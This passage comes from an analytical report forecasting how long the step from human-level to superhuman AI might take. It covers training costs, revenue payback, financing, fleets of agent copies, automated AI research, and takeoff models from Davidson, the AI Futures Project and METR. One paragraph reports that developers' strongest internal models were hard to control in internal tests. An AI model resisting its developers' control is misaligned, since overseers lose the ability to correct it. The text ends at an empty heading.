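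The cost of checking the work may hardly fall. Partly for this reason, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of finished work to fall by much less than a factor of 13 a year. In the eight-hour job described earlier, the agent's attempts cost $200 and checking them cost $240. If the attempts became 90 percent cheaper and checking cost the same, the total would fall by only 41 percent, from $440 to $260.

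Buyers may not get the savings, because many move to the newest and most expensive model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes a 600-fold fall in the price of input tokens from GPT-3 in 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, but this compares the leading model of its time with a cheap one. For frontier models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running a benchmark rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. About half of the measured progress on the science test coincided with higher spending on running the models.

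The price of a human-level agent could therefore fall sharply while its customers' bills rose. That would be better for the developer, because customers who always want the best model bring in more income than customers who want last year's ability at a tenth of the price.

### Dividing the chips

An AI company can use its chips to serve customers, run research experiments or train the next model. Companies rarely publish the split. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get less than a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI used press reports to break down the 2025 spending of three developers. According to its results, as repeated by Awesome Capital (2026), Anthropic spent $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion on compute for training and running models. The Chinese developer Z.ai put 58 percent of its spending in the first half of the year into compute for research and training.

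Training the successor takes computing time that could earn money immediately by serving customers, and it brings in no income until the successor is ready. The more customers pay for the current agent, the more income the developer gives up by training.

Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 100,000 agents and uses half of those chips for a training run that lasts seven and a half months. If the hardware for one agent rents for $5 an hour, the run uses about $1.4 billion of chip time. But if customers would pay $60 an hour for each agent, using the chips for training means giving up $16.4 billion in sales, so a developer with a very profitable agent may delay training its successor.

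This depends on whether the developer can get more chips. If it can rent them for about $5 an hour, the profit from each hour of agent work will cover 11 more hours for training, so selling more work lets it train sooner. This doesn't work during a shortage, because higher rents absorb most of the profit.

The evidence from 2026 points to a shortage of computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing costs are falling quickly but usage is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising and the industry still can't meet demand. Anthropic's third-quarter costs included $5 billion of short-term computing commitments at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that spending on compute grows fourfold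 a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year. The two companies' computing power grows even faster than their spending, because each dollar buys more computing every year. Both are therefore taking a growing share of the world's supply, which can't continue indefinitely.

The shortage could ease. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If a human-level agent needed ten times as much memory, the chips could still run 3 million to 17 million, although some of the memory would go to training and other uses.

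Falling running costs also free chips for training, but only if demand grows more slowly than costs fall. Suppose serving customers takes 60 percent of a developer's chips. If each job needs a quarter as much chip time a year later, the same work takes 15 percent of the chips, which frees 45 percent for training. If customers also order four times as much work, no chips are freed. The developer can keep some chips free by limiting how much each customer may use or by selling a distilled version of the model. It can also raise the price, which brings in more money from fewer chips but may send customers to a rival.

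### Could the income cover a tenfold larger run?

We can estimate the cost of a leading training run from the cost of its data center. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the upfront cost spread over five years, the total is $8.5 billion a year, so a run that fills the whole site for seven and a half months costs about $5.3 billion. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the largest AI data centers are approaching one gigawatt, so few runs at the end of 2026 can cost much more than this, and many cost far less.

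A run with ten times the operations would cost about $50 billion at today's prices. On the usual trend, though, training compute takes about 1.7 years to grow tenfold, and by then a dollar should buy about twice as much compute. The run would then cost about $25 billion, or $20 billion more than the current one. This estimate may be too low, because Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate the run would cost more than $40 billion.

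Anthropic's finances show how much a successful AI company has left to spend. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) reports that its revenue rose from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss, which 24/7 Wall St. puts at $567 million. Compute and infrastructure took 58 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent in the second quarter. These figures imply that the compute bill grew by almost 80 percent in three months, while revenue grew by about 45 percent.

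Customer revenue therefore paid for nearly everything Anthropic did that quarter, including research and training, but left no surplus for a much larger training run. OpenAI appears to rely more on investors. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In August, OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

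The extra income a developer would need depends on whether its other computing has to grow along with the training run. If only the run grows, the developer needs another $20 billion. If experiments and serving customers also use ten times the compute, annual compute spending at a company with Anthropic's costs would rise from $40 billion to about $200 billion. To keep compute at 58 percent of revenue, the company would need sales of about $345 billion a year, five times the level of late 2026.

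Fivefold growth in 1.7 years would be slower than this industry's recent growth. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. But Blodget calculates that Anthropic's revenue barely grew from July to September. Either a shortage of chips or a shortage of customers could explain the slowdown, and the quarterly totals don't show which.

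### How long would the agent take to earn the money?

Whether the income could pay for the successor depends on how long the agent keeps selling. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. A frontier model's share of revenue halved in 12 weeks and fell by 96 percent in its first year. AI developers stopped serving a typical model after 16 months.

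Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so a model could lose share without losing much revenue. The median frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew faster than the large AI companies. If it had grown only as fast as their revenue, the median model's sales would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent. Large firms that have built a model into their systems probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers. The half-life also varied by type of work. It was nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, and there was no decline in translation.

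We can use these rates in a simple payback calculation. It assumes that:

- the developer's existing business breaks even after paying for a $5 billion training run;
- the human-level agent adds $1 billion a week in sales at launch, on top of the existing business;
- the chips that serve those sales cost 40 percent of the revenue, leaving $600 million a week;
- the tenfold larger run costs $25 billion, so the agent has to earn an extra $20 billion.

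| Agent's sales after launch | Surplus over 16 months | Time to earn $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at $1 billion a week | $42 billion | 33 weeks |
| Fall 8 percent in a year | $39 billion | 34 weeks |
| Fall 70 percent in a year | $21 billion | 64 weeks |
| Halve every 12 weeks | $10 billion | Never |

In the first two cases, the agent earns enough to pay for its successor within about eight months, which is less time than the successor would take to train and test. In the third, it earns enough just before the developer would normally retire it. In the last case, which assumes that the agent rapidly loses share in a market that isn't growing, it earns only half of the extra $20 billion.

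The launch figure of $1 billion a week is a guess. One new model would be adding more than three-quarters to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $1.3 billion a week. That may be modest for an agent that can do most intellectual work, but it would be a lot for one that is too expensive for most jobs. If sales started at $500 million a week and stayed there, earning the $20 billion would take 67 weeks.

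The calculation also leaves out what developers learn from each model that helps them build the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this know-how loses 40 to 50 percent of its value a year, much less than a model does. A training run that never earns back its cost in sales may still be worthwhile if it makes the next model better or cheaper to train.

### Money from investors

Most developers won't wait until they have saved up for the successor. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. If all of it were available for training, it would cover the $25 billion run three times. It would also pay for two years of Anthropic's computing at the late-2026 rate, but only about five months at $200 billion a year.

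After the first day of trading, investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. At that valuation, selling another 5 percent would raise almost $88 billion, more than its current annual revenue. Investors who believed that a superhuman system was close might pay for the successor even if the first agent lost money. But the share price depends on expectations, so a disappointing agent could reduce both the company's income and the amount it could raise by selling shares.

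Building the site costs much more than the run itself. At $38 billion per gigawatt, and with chips twice as cost-effective as today's, a site large enough for the tenfold run would cost about $190 billion to build and equip. An agent that earned a surplus of $600 million a week would take six years to cover that. In practice, cloud companies and lenders pay for most of the construction, and the developer pays rent. The owner can use the site for other models and customers after the run ends, so it doesn't have to recover the whole cost from one successor.

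Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. That seems right for the next training run, which would cost little compared with what investors have already provided, but it is less certain for the run after that. In June Epoch AI projected that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would spend more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations bring in, which would leave them more dependent on borrowing. Blodget notes that smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave have already borrowed tens of billions of dollars, and that interest rates are rising. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year worldwide, so another tenfold increase would take up a noticeable part of the world economy.

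### What could reduce the income

Rivals can use distillation too. A competitor could give the agent a million tasks and train its own model on the answers. If each answer were 10,000 tokens long, the answers would cost $400,000 at Fable 5.2's output price, compared with billions of dollars for the original training run. The competitor would still have to pay for its own base model and training. The copy would probably be less reliable on unusual tasks, but it could take customers with simpler work and force down the agent's price.

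A developer can make copying harder by hiding the agent's reasoning, limiting how much each customer can buy and blocking accounts that seem to be collecting training data. These measures are not fully effective because a useful agent has to show customers its finished work, so the developer's advantage lasts only until the copies catch up. On Epoch AI's measure of cybersecurity ability, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones, though this is not evidence that distillation closed the gap. Cheaper models have not yet taken most of the revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

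Newer models threaten the agent's income even if nobody copies it. In the OpenRouter data, newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the revenue share that a model lost, while the developer's own newer models took only a tenth to a third (the estimates come from different methods, so they needn't add up to 100%). A developer that delayed the successor to protect the first agent's sales would probably lose most of those sales to competitors anyway. This gives it a reason to train the successor quickly, even when the chips would earn more that month by serving customers.

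The developer may also decide that the agent is too dangerous to sell. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and these stronger models have been hard to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

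In the payback example, each month off the market costs the developer about $2.6 billion. Waiting can also lower later sales, because a model's value depends on how it compares with its rivals. If competitors kept improving at the usual rate, an agent released six months late might start with about a fifth of the market share it could have had. If the other leading developers also held back their best models, customers would have less reason to leave the older models, which would keep earning for longer.

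A developer that withholds an agent also doesn't need chips to run it for customers. It could use those chips to train the successor, provided that older models and investors brought in enough money to pay for the run. The length of the interval would then depend less on the lost sales than on whether the developer was willing to train a stronger model when it already considered the current one unsafe to release.

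## How much could human-level agents shorten the wait?

A developer that decides not to sell its first human-level agent can still use it for AI research. The waiting times calculated earlier from compute growth leave out most of this help, so the successor could arrive sooner than they imply. The developer might not need a successor, because many thousands of copies of the agent might together outperform any group of people.

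### How many copies the training cluster can run

When a training run ends, its chips are free to run the finished model. Lukas Finnveden worked out how many copies they could run in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). By the formulas given earlier, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations, and running it takes 2 × N per token. If the training run lasts T seconds, the same cluster can process:

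(6 × N × D ÷ T) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D ÷ T tokens a second

The number of copies a training cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's size, which cancels out of the calculation. A cluster that trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 140 days can then run that model at about 5 million tokens a second. This is enough for about 80,000 copies at 62 tokens a second each.

A larger training run lets the developer run more copies, even though each copy needs more compute. Under the square-root rule, a run with 100 times the compute uses ten times as many training tokens. If that run takes as long as the smaller one, its cluster can process ten times as many tokens a second.

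Finnveden applied the formula to an enormous hypothetical run. He put the world's AI chips in 2023 at 4 × 10²¹ operations a second and assumed that a quarter of them trained one model for a year, with 20 tokens per parameter. Because chips often reach only half their full speed, he doubled the operations needed for each token. The model would have about 11 trillion parameters and 220 trillion training tokens:

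3 × (2.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens) ÷ (3 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 22 million tokens a second

With slightly different rounding, Finnveden gets 23 million tokens a second, or roughly 500,000 streams of 50 tokens a second. He thinks a quarter of the world's chips is probably too much to assume, since many chips lack the memory for such a large model. But the supply of chips has grown a great deal since 2023, and Epoch AI's memory estimate allows for millions of copies of even a much larger agent.

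Suppose 10,000 people are doing AI research at any moment. At 23 million tokens a second, AI systems would produce 2,300 tokens for every second of a researcher's time. They could match the researchers' total output even if they needed 2,300 tokens to do what a researcher does in one second. Finnveden concludes that AI will do most AI research before any single system thinks as well as a researcher. His conclusion assumes that quantity can make up for quality, which he acknowledges may be wrong.

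### When is a crowd of agents superhuman?

Measured by hours of work, copies of the first agent could quickly pass DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence. Each copy produces text about 21 times as fast as a person speaks, and works 168 hours a week instead of 40. In a year, 80,000 copies would produce as much text as 7 million people talking throughout their working hours. If the group of experts in DeepMind's threshold has 50,000 members, its ten years of work come to 500,000 person-years, which the copies would match in less than a month.

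*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 forum post, similarly argues that a fleet of a million AGIs might amount to a collective superintelligence, which the developer would have as soon as training finished. In that case, there would be almost no wait between human-level and superhuman AI.

But the threshold refers to experts, and each copy is only as capable as an ordinary person. A thousand average chess players can't match a grandmaster by conferring. Many copies, like one agent making many attempts, do best when a correct answer is easy to check. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are less independent than those of 80,000 people.

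Steps that have to happen in order set another limit. If a share f of a project can be divided among any number of workers and the rest can't, the greatest possible speed-up is:

1 ÷ (1 − f)

Amdahl's law limits how much time extra copies can save. If 90 percent of the work can be divided among copies, even a million of them finish at most ten times sooner than one. Copies that think 20 times as fast as people would also speed up the remaining tenth, unless it consists of waiting for an experiment, a delivery or a training run.

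Agents can share their thinking faster than human teams can, because a model can read a long text all at once, although it writes one token at a time. Finnveden describes an AI that splits into ten copies, follows ten lines of thought, and then reads all ten before it splits again. A human team would need long meetings to share as much.

Copies can also share what they learn, because developers can train one copy on a new skill and give the same update to all the others. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* objected that a million identical copies waste much of their potential. A model trained only on genetic sequences should predict them better than one of the same size also trained on computer code. But once copies specialise, an update made for one no longer fits the rest. Human organisations gain a lot from specialisation, so developers would probably have to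 give up some of this sharing.

A fleet of human-level agents could therefore be superhuman at large software projects or mathematical searches from the start, but probably not at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### Agents that improve their successors

Copies of human-level agents could do AI research, including writing code, designing experiments, looking for errors and building training tasks. If they find better methods, effective compute rises and the next model arrives sooner. That model would be a better researcher, so the one after it may arrive sooner still.

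Research labour could grow very quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. While AI does little of the research, its growth hardly affects the total. But if AI did as much research as people and its contribution then grew tenfold in a year, the total would rise more than fivefold.

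More research does not guarantee that progress keeps speeding up, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Progress accelerates only if each gain in ability adds more research effort than the next gain requires. We can write this as a ratio:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = growth in research needed ÷ growth in research done per month

Suppose the efficiency of algorithms doubles in six months, and each further doubling needs 40 percent more research than the one before. The outcome then depends on how much each doubling improves the agents' research:

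| Increase in monthly research per doubling | Length of next doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7 times the last | 19 months |
| 40% | Same as the last | 5 years |
| 17% | 1.2 times the last | 13 years |

Ten doublings are a gain of about 1,000-fold, the placeholder used earlier for the gap between human and superhuman level. Small differences in the ratio therefore change the interval from less than two years to more than a decade. In the fastest case, any number of doublings would take less than 20 months under the formula. That can't happen, since there must be some limit to an algorithm's efficiency, but that limit might be far beyond superhuman level.

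The example also holds the number of chips constant. Developers keep adding chips, so progress may slow less than in the last row, even when the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

### More researchers, same number of chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and most of these tests need a lot of computing power. Adding agents doesn't provide more chips for the tests, and the agents need some of the existing chips to run.

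Suppose 1,000 human researchers share a cluster that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second. Each has 10¹⁶ operations a second, enough to finish an experiment of 10²² operations in about 12 days. The developer then uses half of the cluster to run 40,000 agents and divides the other half among them for experiments. Each agent's share is 80 times smaller than a researcher's was, so the same experiment takes two and a half years. In practice the agents would pool their chips and run only the most promising experiments, so most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

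Forecasters usually describe this limit with a formula in which labour and compute each have an exponent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, gives labour much less weight, with an exponent between about 0.1 and 0.35. If research compute stays the same, extra labour speeds up progress by these factors:

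| Exponent on labour | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 13 | 45 |
| 0.35 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 11 |
| 0.10 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

A thousandfold increase in labour would only double the pace with the lowest exponent, but with the highest it would shorten a three-year interval to less than a month, if ideas didn't get harder to find. Nobody has measured the exponent over such a large range, and it might not stay constant.

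Agents could ease the limit by getting more out of each experiment. They can catch bugs before a test starts, stop failing tests early and choose more informative ones. In TasteVal, the test of research judgement described earlier, the best model needed less than half as much compute for experiments as the best human expert. Halving the compute each experiment needs would help as much as doubling the chips available for research.

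Some methods work only at large scale, so small experiments can't show whether they are any good. The final training run also still takes several months. Agents may make it more efficient and catch faults, but they can't start the successor's pretraining before a suitable cluster is free. Improvements to reinforcement learning or to the software around the model, however, can reach users within weeks.

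### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds was an early attempt to combine this feedback with growth in spending and hardware. It defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional, whether or not businesses have adopted it. An agent that does most intellectual work about as well as an ordinary person would appear during that period.

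Davidson's model starts from the compute needed to train AI capable of full automation using 2020 algorithms. His median estimate is 10³⁶ operations, and his best guess is that AI able to do 20 percent of tasks would need 10,000 times less. Developers move from the lower level to the higher one by using more training compute and finding better algorithms. In the model, how fast chips and algorithms improve depends on research effort, which in turn depends on spending and on how many research tasks AI can do.

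When AI can do 20 percent of tasks in the economy, Davidson expects it to do 20 to 40 percent of the tasks in AI research and to speed that research up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The effect grows as AI takes over more of the work. In his simulations, this speedup shortens the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. He expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps 100-fold. Closing a 10,000-fold gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth a year and two years at 100-fold.

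Davidson estimates that, if progress has no sudden jumps, there is about a 15 percent chance that the takeoff lasts less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it lasts less than five. His overall estimate, which he calls far from robust, is 25 percent for under a year and 50 percent for under three. Superintelligence would probably follow within a year of the end of the takeoff, because AI able to do every cognitive task would supply a huge amount of research labour.

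His main reason for expecting a slower takeoff is that AI may be much better suited to some tasks than others. Tasks with plenty of training data and answers that are easy to check could be automated long before the rest. Spending can also rise faster than the supply of skilled people and chips. A reason to expect a faster takeoff is that it is hard to automate a fifth of a job when its parts depend on one another, so AI that can do 20 percent of tasks might not be far from doing them all. His comparison of chimpanzee and human brains also suggests that this gap is small.

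The starting assumption of 10³⁶ operations now looks high. If a leading run in 2026 uses 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, as Nesov estimated, and algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, the run is equivalent to about 10³⁰ operations with 2020 methods, or 6 × 10³¹ if the yearly gain was sixfold. Models trained on this much compute already do a good deal of professional work, which would be surprising if full automation still required at least 10,000 times as much. If the requirement is about 10³¹, Davidson's chance of a takeoff in under a year rises to 40 percent, and in under three years to 70 percent. A developer that reached full automation with that much compute would be using only a small part of the world's chips, so it could quickly take over more of them.

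### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model focuses on software research and separates the skill of writing code from that of deciding which experiments to run. The second skill, called research taste, includes choosing a direction and learning the right lesson from a result.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, which replaces a project's coding staff. The model estimates when it will arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend and adjusting for changes in compute, labour and AI's own help. Once it arrives, experiments start sooner, but people still choose which ones to run. The second stage ends when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher and people no longer contribute to the research. How long this takes depends on how good the Automated Coder's judgement already is, how fast it improves, and how short the project is of chips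 for experiments.

During the third stage, AI improves itself to superintelligence and beyond. By then, more code helps less and less because the supply of chips limits how many experiments the project can run. A very fast takeoff usually requires better judgement to make each doubling of AI's research speed-up come sooner than the last, even with no extra chips or coding ability.

With Eli Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the one before if only judgement improves. But in 38 percent of the simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as much as in the project's older *AI 2027* model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Adding growth in compute shortens the takeoff in all of these cases.

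In 26 percent of the simulations, AI goes from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and in 43 percent it takes under three years. Lifland raises these figures to 30 and 60 percent because he thinks the model misses ways around the shortage of chips, such as AI speeding up the design and production of hardware, or projects with plenty of labour choosing research that needs fewer experiments. The 17 points he adds to the three-year figure come from his judgement rather than from the model.

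Papers from 2026 often use a shorter span from the same group. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's full-speed estimate of 18 months from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, the project's top-expert milestone. This estimate excludes any further time to superintelligence.

Gan, an economist, builds a simple scenario around the figure. Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, which doubles every six months. As AI improves from one milestone to the other, it also makes research ten times as fast for the same compute. Solving his equation with one or both of these removed gives a rough idea of what each contributes:

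| Help from better AI | Compute doubles every six months | Compute stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Research becomes ten times as fast | 18 months | 32 months |
| No increase in research speed | 30 months | 81 months |

In this scenario, the feedback saves a year if compute keeps growing and about four years if it doesn't. AI takes about 15 months to get halfway between the milestones and only three more to finish, so an observer at the halfway point would badly overestimate the time remaining. These results follow from Gan's assumptions, especially the tenfold speed-up, and are not independent evidence for an 18-month takeoff.

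### A model in which people always do some of the work

Kwa's note for METR simplifies the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. Kwa objected that one parameter of the older model, which controls whether time horizons grow ever faster, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

In Kwa's own model, the automated share of AI research, f, approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. People do the rest, so AI multiplies labour by 1 ÷ (1 − f), as in Amdahl's law. Kwa assumed that AI had automated between 25 and 50 percent of the work by January 2026, which would make researchers 1.3 to 2 times as productive. At 99 percent, they would be 100 times as productive.

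The median forecast reaches 99 percent automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations show research output 300 to 3,000 times higher than at the start, though the model excludes superhuman research taste and runaway software progress. Much of the increase comes from the growing supply of chips. Kwa assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly.

The model's 2032 date is a forecast for the automation of AI research, and the model doesn't estimate how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. It does show that AI could greatly speed up research even if people always remained a bottleneck. The projected rise in output of at least 300-fold would be less certain if chip supplies grew more slowly than Kwa expects.

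### What METR found at Anthropic

When the AI Futures Project published its model, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected little new evidence about takeoff speeds within a year. Ten months later, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With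 models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check these judgements properly.

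If we apply the speed-up to effective compute, a 1,000-fold gap that would take three years at the old pace takes 26 months at 1.4 times that pace, 18 months at twice the pace and a year at three times. We should not subtract this saving from a forecast that already uses the faster pace of 2026, because some of the help from AI has arrived before the first human-level agent. Only help beyond the current level would shorten the interval further.

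Anthropic estimates, based on ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended this trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

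### How much faster would researchers have to be?

For overall progress to double, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the steps:

- If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast.
- Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If both matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
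- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for late 2026 is therefore about ten times.

Cotra compares the tenfold speed-up to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, rather than each having a team of ten. Some Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

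A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 26 percent. If Claude had fully automated 26 percent of the work and hadn't helped with the rest, Amdahl's law would make researchers only 1.35 times as productive. A tenfold gain would require automating 90 percent of the work. Claude presumably also does much of the work on projects that people lead, so the 26 percent understates its contribution. But for both figures to be right, Claude would have to speed up those projects enormously.

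Forecasters outside the company had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR now thinks the acceleration may have begun earlier than Anthropic recognised. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

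### Did AI cause the speed-up?

Faster progress after October 2025 does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026) that OpenAI's models went through a very similar change in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and its scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later.

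The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation. If Anthropic was catching up with a method its rival already had, its progress would accelerate more than the industry's. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it claims, based partly on evidence the public can't see, that AI explains most of the pace a year later. A delayed gain from reinforcement learning should fade as developers run out of cheap ways to expand that training. If Anthropic's progress stays this fast or gets faster through 2027, nostalgebraist's explanation will look much weaker.

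Tadepalli accepts that AI helped but attributes much of the speed-up to more computing power. A company has a strong reason to give its researchers more computing for experiments when they produce more ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling software progress takes 3.5 times the labour if only labour increases, but only twice the labour if research compute also doubles. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up when compute rises in step with labour. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments use a separate part of the budget.

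If Tadepalli is right, human-level agents would shorten the interval most at a company that could keep buying chips for them, and much less at one that had already committed all its chips. Tadepalli's view also implies that a limit on research compute would slow progress even if it didn't restrict the agents themselves.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that better models have added far more research labour than he expected, so he now thinks AI will automate AI research sooner. He is less sure that progress will keep accelerating after that. A twofold speed-up from labour is evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage of experiments would prevent even that much, but the shortage could still become severe later. In a revised version a week later, Davidson adds that his change of view depends on taking METR's findings at face value.

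In these formulas, if chips for experiments are held constant, each further doubling of the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour if the exponent on labour is 0.55, and more than seven times as much if it is 0.35. In the AI Futures Model, labour and compute are slightly harder to substitute for each other, so each doubling needs a larger proportional increase in labour than the last, until more labour no longer helps. A developer with millions of human-level agents could supply several such increases, but by then running the agents would use chips that their experiments also need.

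## How many months or years do the estimates give?

If the agents give no help with research, the interval depends on how much compute separates human-level from superhuman AI and how fast developers can add it. The division used earlier needs one more term, for any delay that the growth rate does not already cover:

interval in years = orders of magnitude in the gap ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year + extra delay

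Comparing chimpanzee and human brains suggests a gap of one order of magnitude. At the other extreme, a superhuman model might need 1,000 times as many parameters as the first human-level agent. If its training length grows in proportion, it would need a million times the compute (1,000 × 1,000), a gap of six orders of magnitude.

Chess suggests a figure in between. In a 2025 podcast, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that chess programs needed about five orders of magnitude of improvement, counting hardware and software combined, to climb from a club player's rating of 1,200 to a world champion's 2,800.

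The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows about tenfold. With no extra delay, the intervals are:

| Gap | 4-fold growth a year | 10-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude (brains) | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 5 orders (chess) | 8.3 years | 5 years |
| 6 orders (1,000 times the parameters and training length) | 10 years | 6 years |

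The length of the interval depends most on the size of the gap. Widening the gap from one order of magnitude to six makes the interval six times as long, while the choice of growth rate changes it by a factor of only 1.7.

The growth rate is also harder to sustain over a large gap, because spending can't keep rising 2.5-fold a year for long. If spending stopped rising after three years while chips and algorithms kept improving at their usual rates, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year from then on instead of tenfold. A gap of six orders of magnitude would then take 7.6 years to close instead of six.

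### When to add time for training and testing

Training and testing the successor takes 10 to 14 months once its cluster is ready. In most cases, adding this time to the interval would count the same delay twice. If the gap is one order of magnitude, it would also roughly double the interval.

Suppose a developer's cluster is ready in January 2027, and the human-level agent trained on it is finished in January 2028. A second cluster, which can supply ten times the effective compute, is ready in January 2028, and the successor trained on it is finished in January 2029. The two models are finished 12 months apart, the same as the gap between the clusters, because each model takes a year to finish after its cluster is ready.

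The delays change the result only if they differ. If the successor needs 15 months instead of 12, the interval is three months longer. It is also longer if the developer leaves the new cluster idle while deciding whether to go ahead. If the successor's run started before the first agent was finished, the interval may be shorter than the formula gives.

### Surveys of AI researchers

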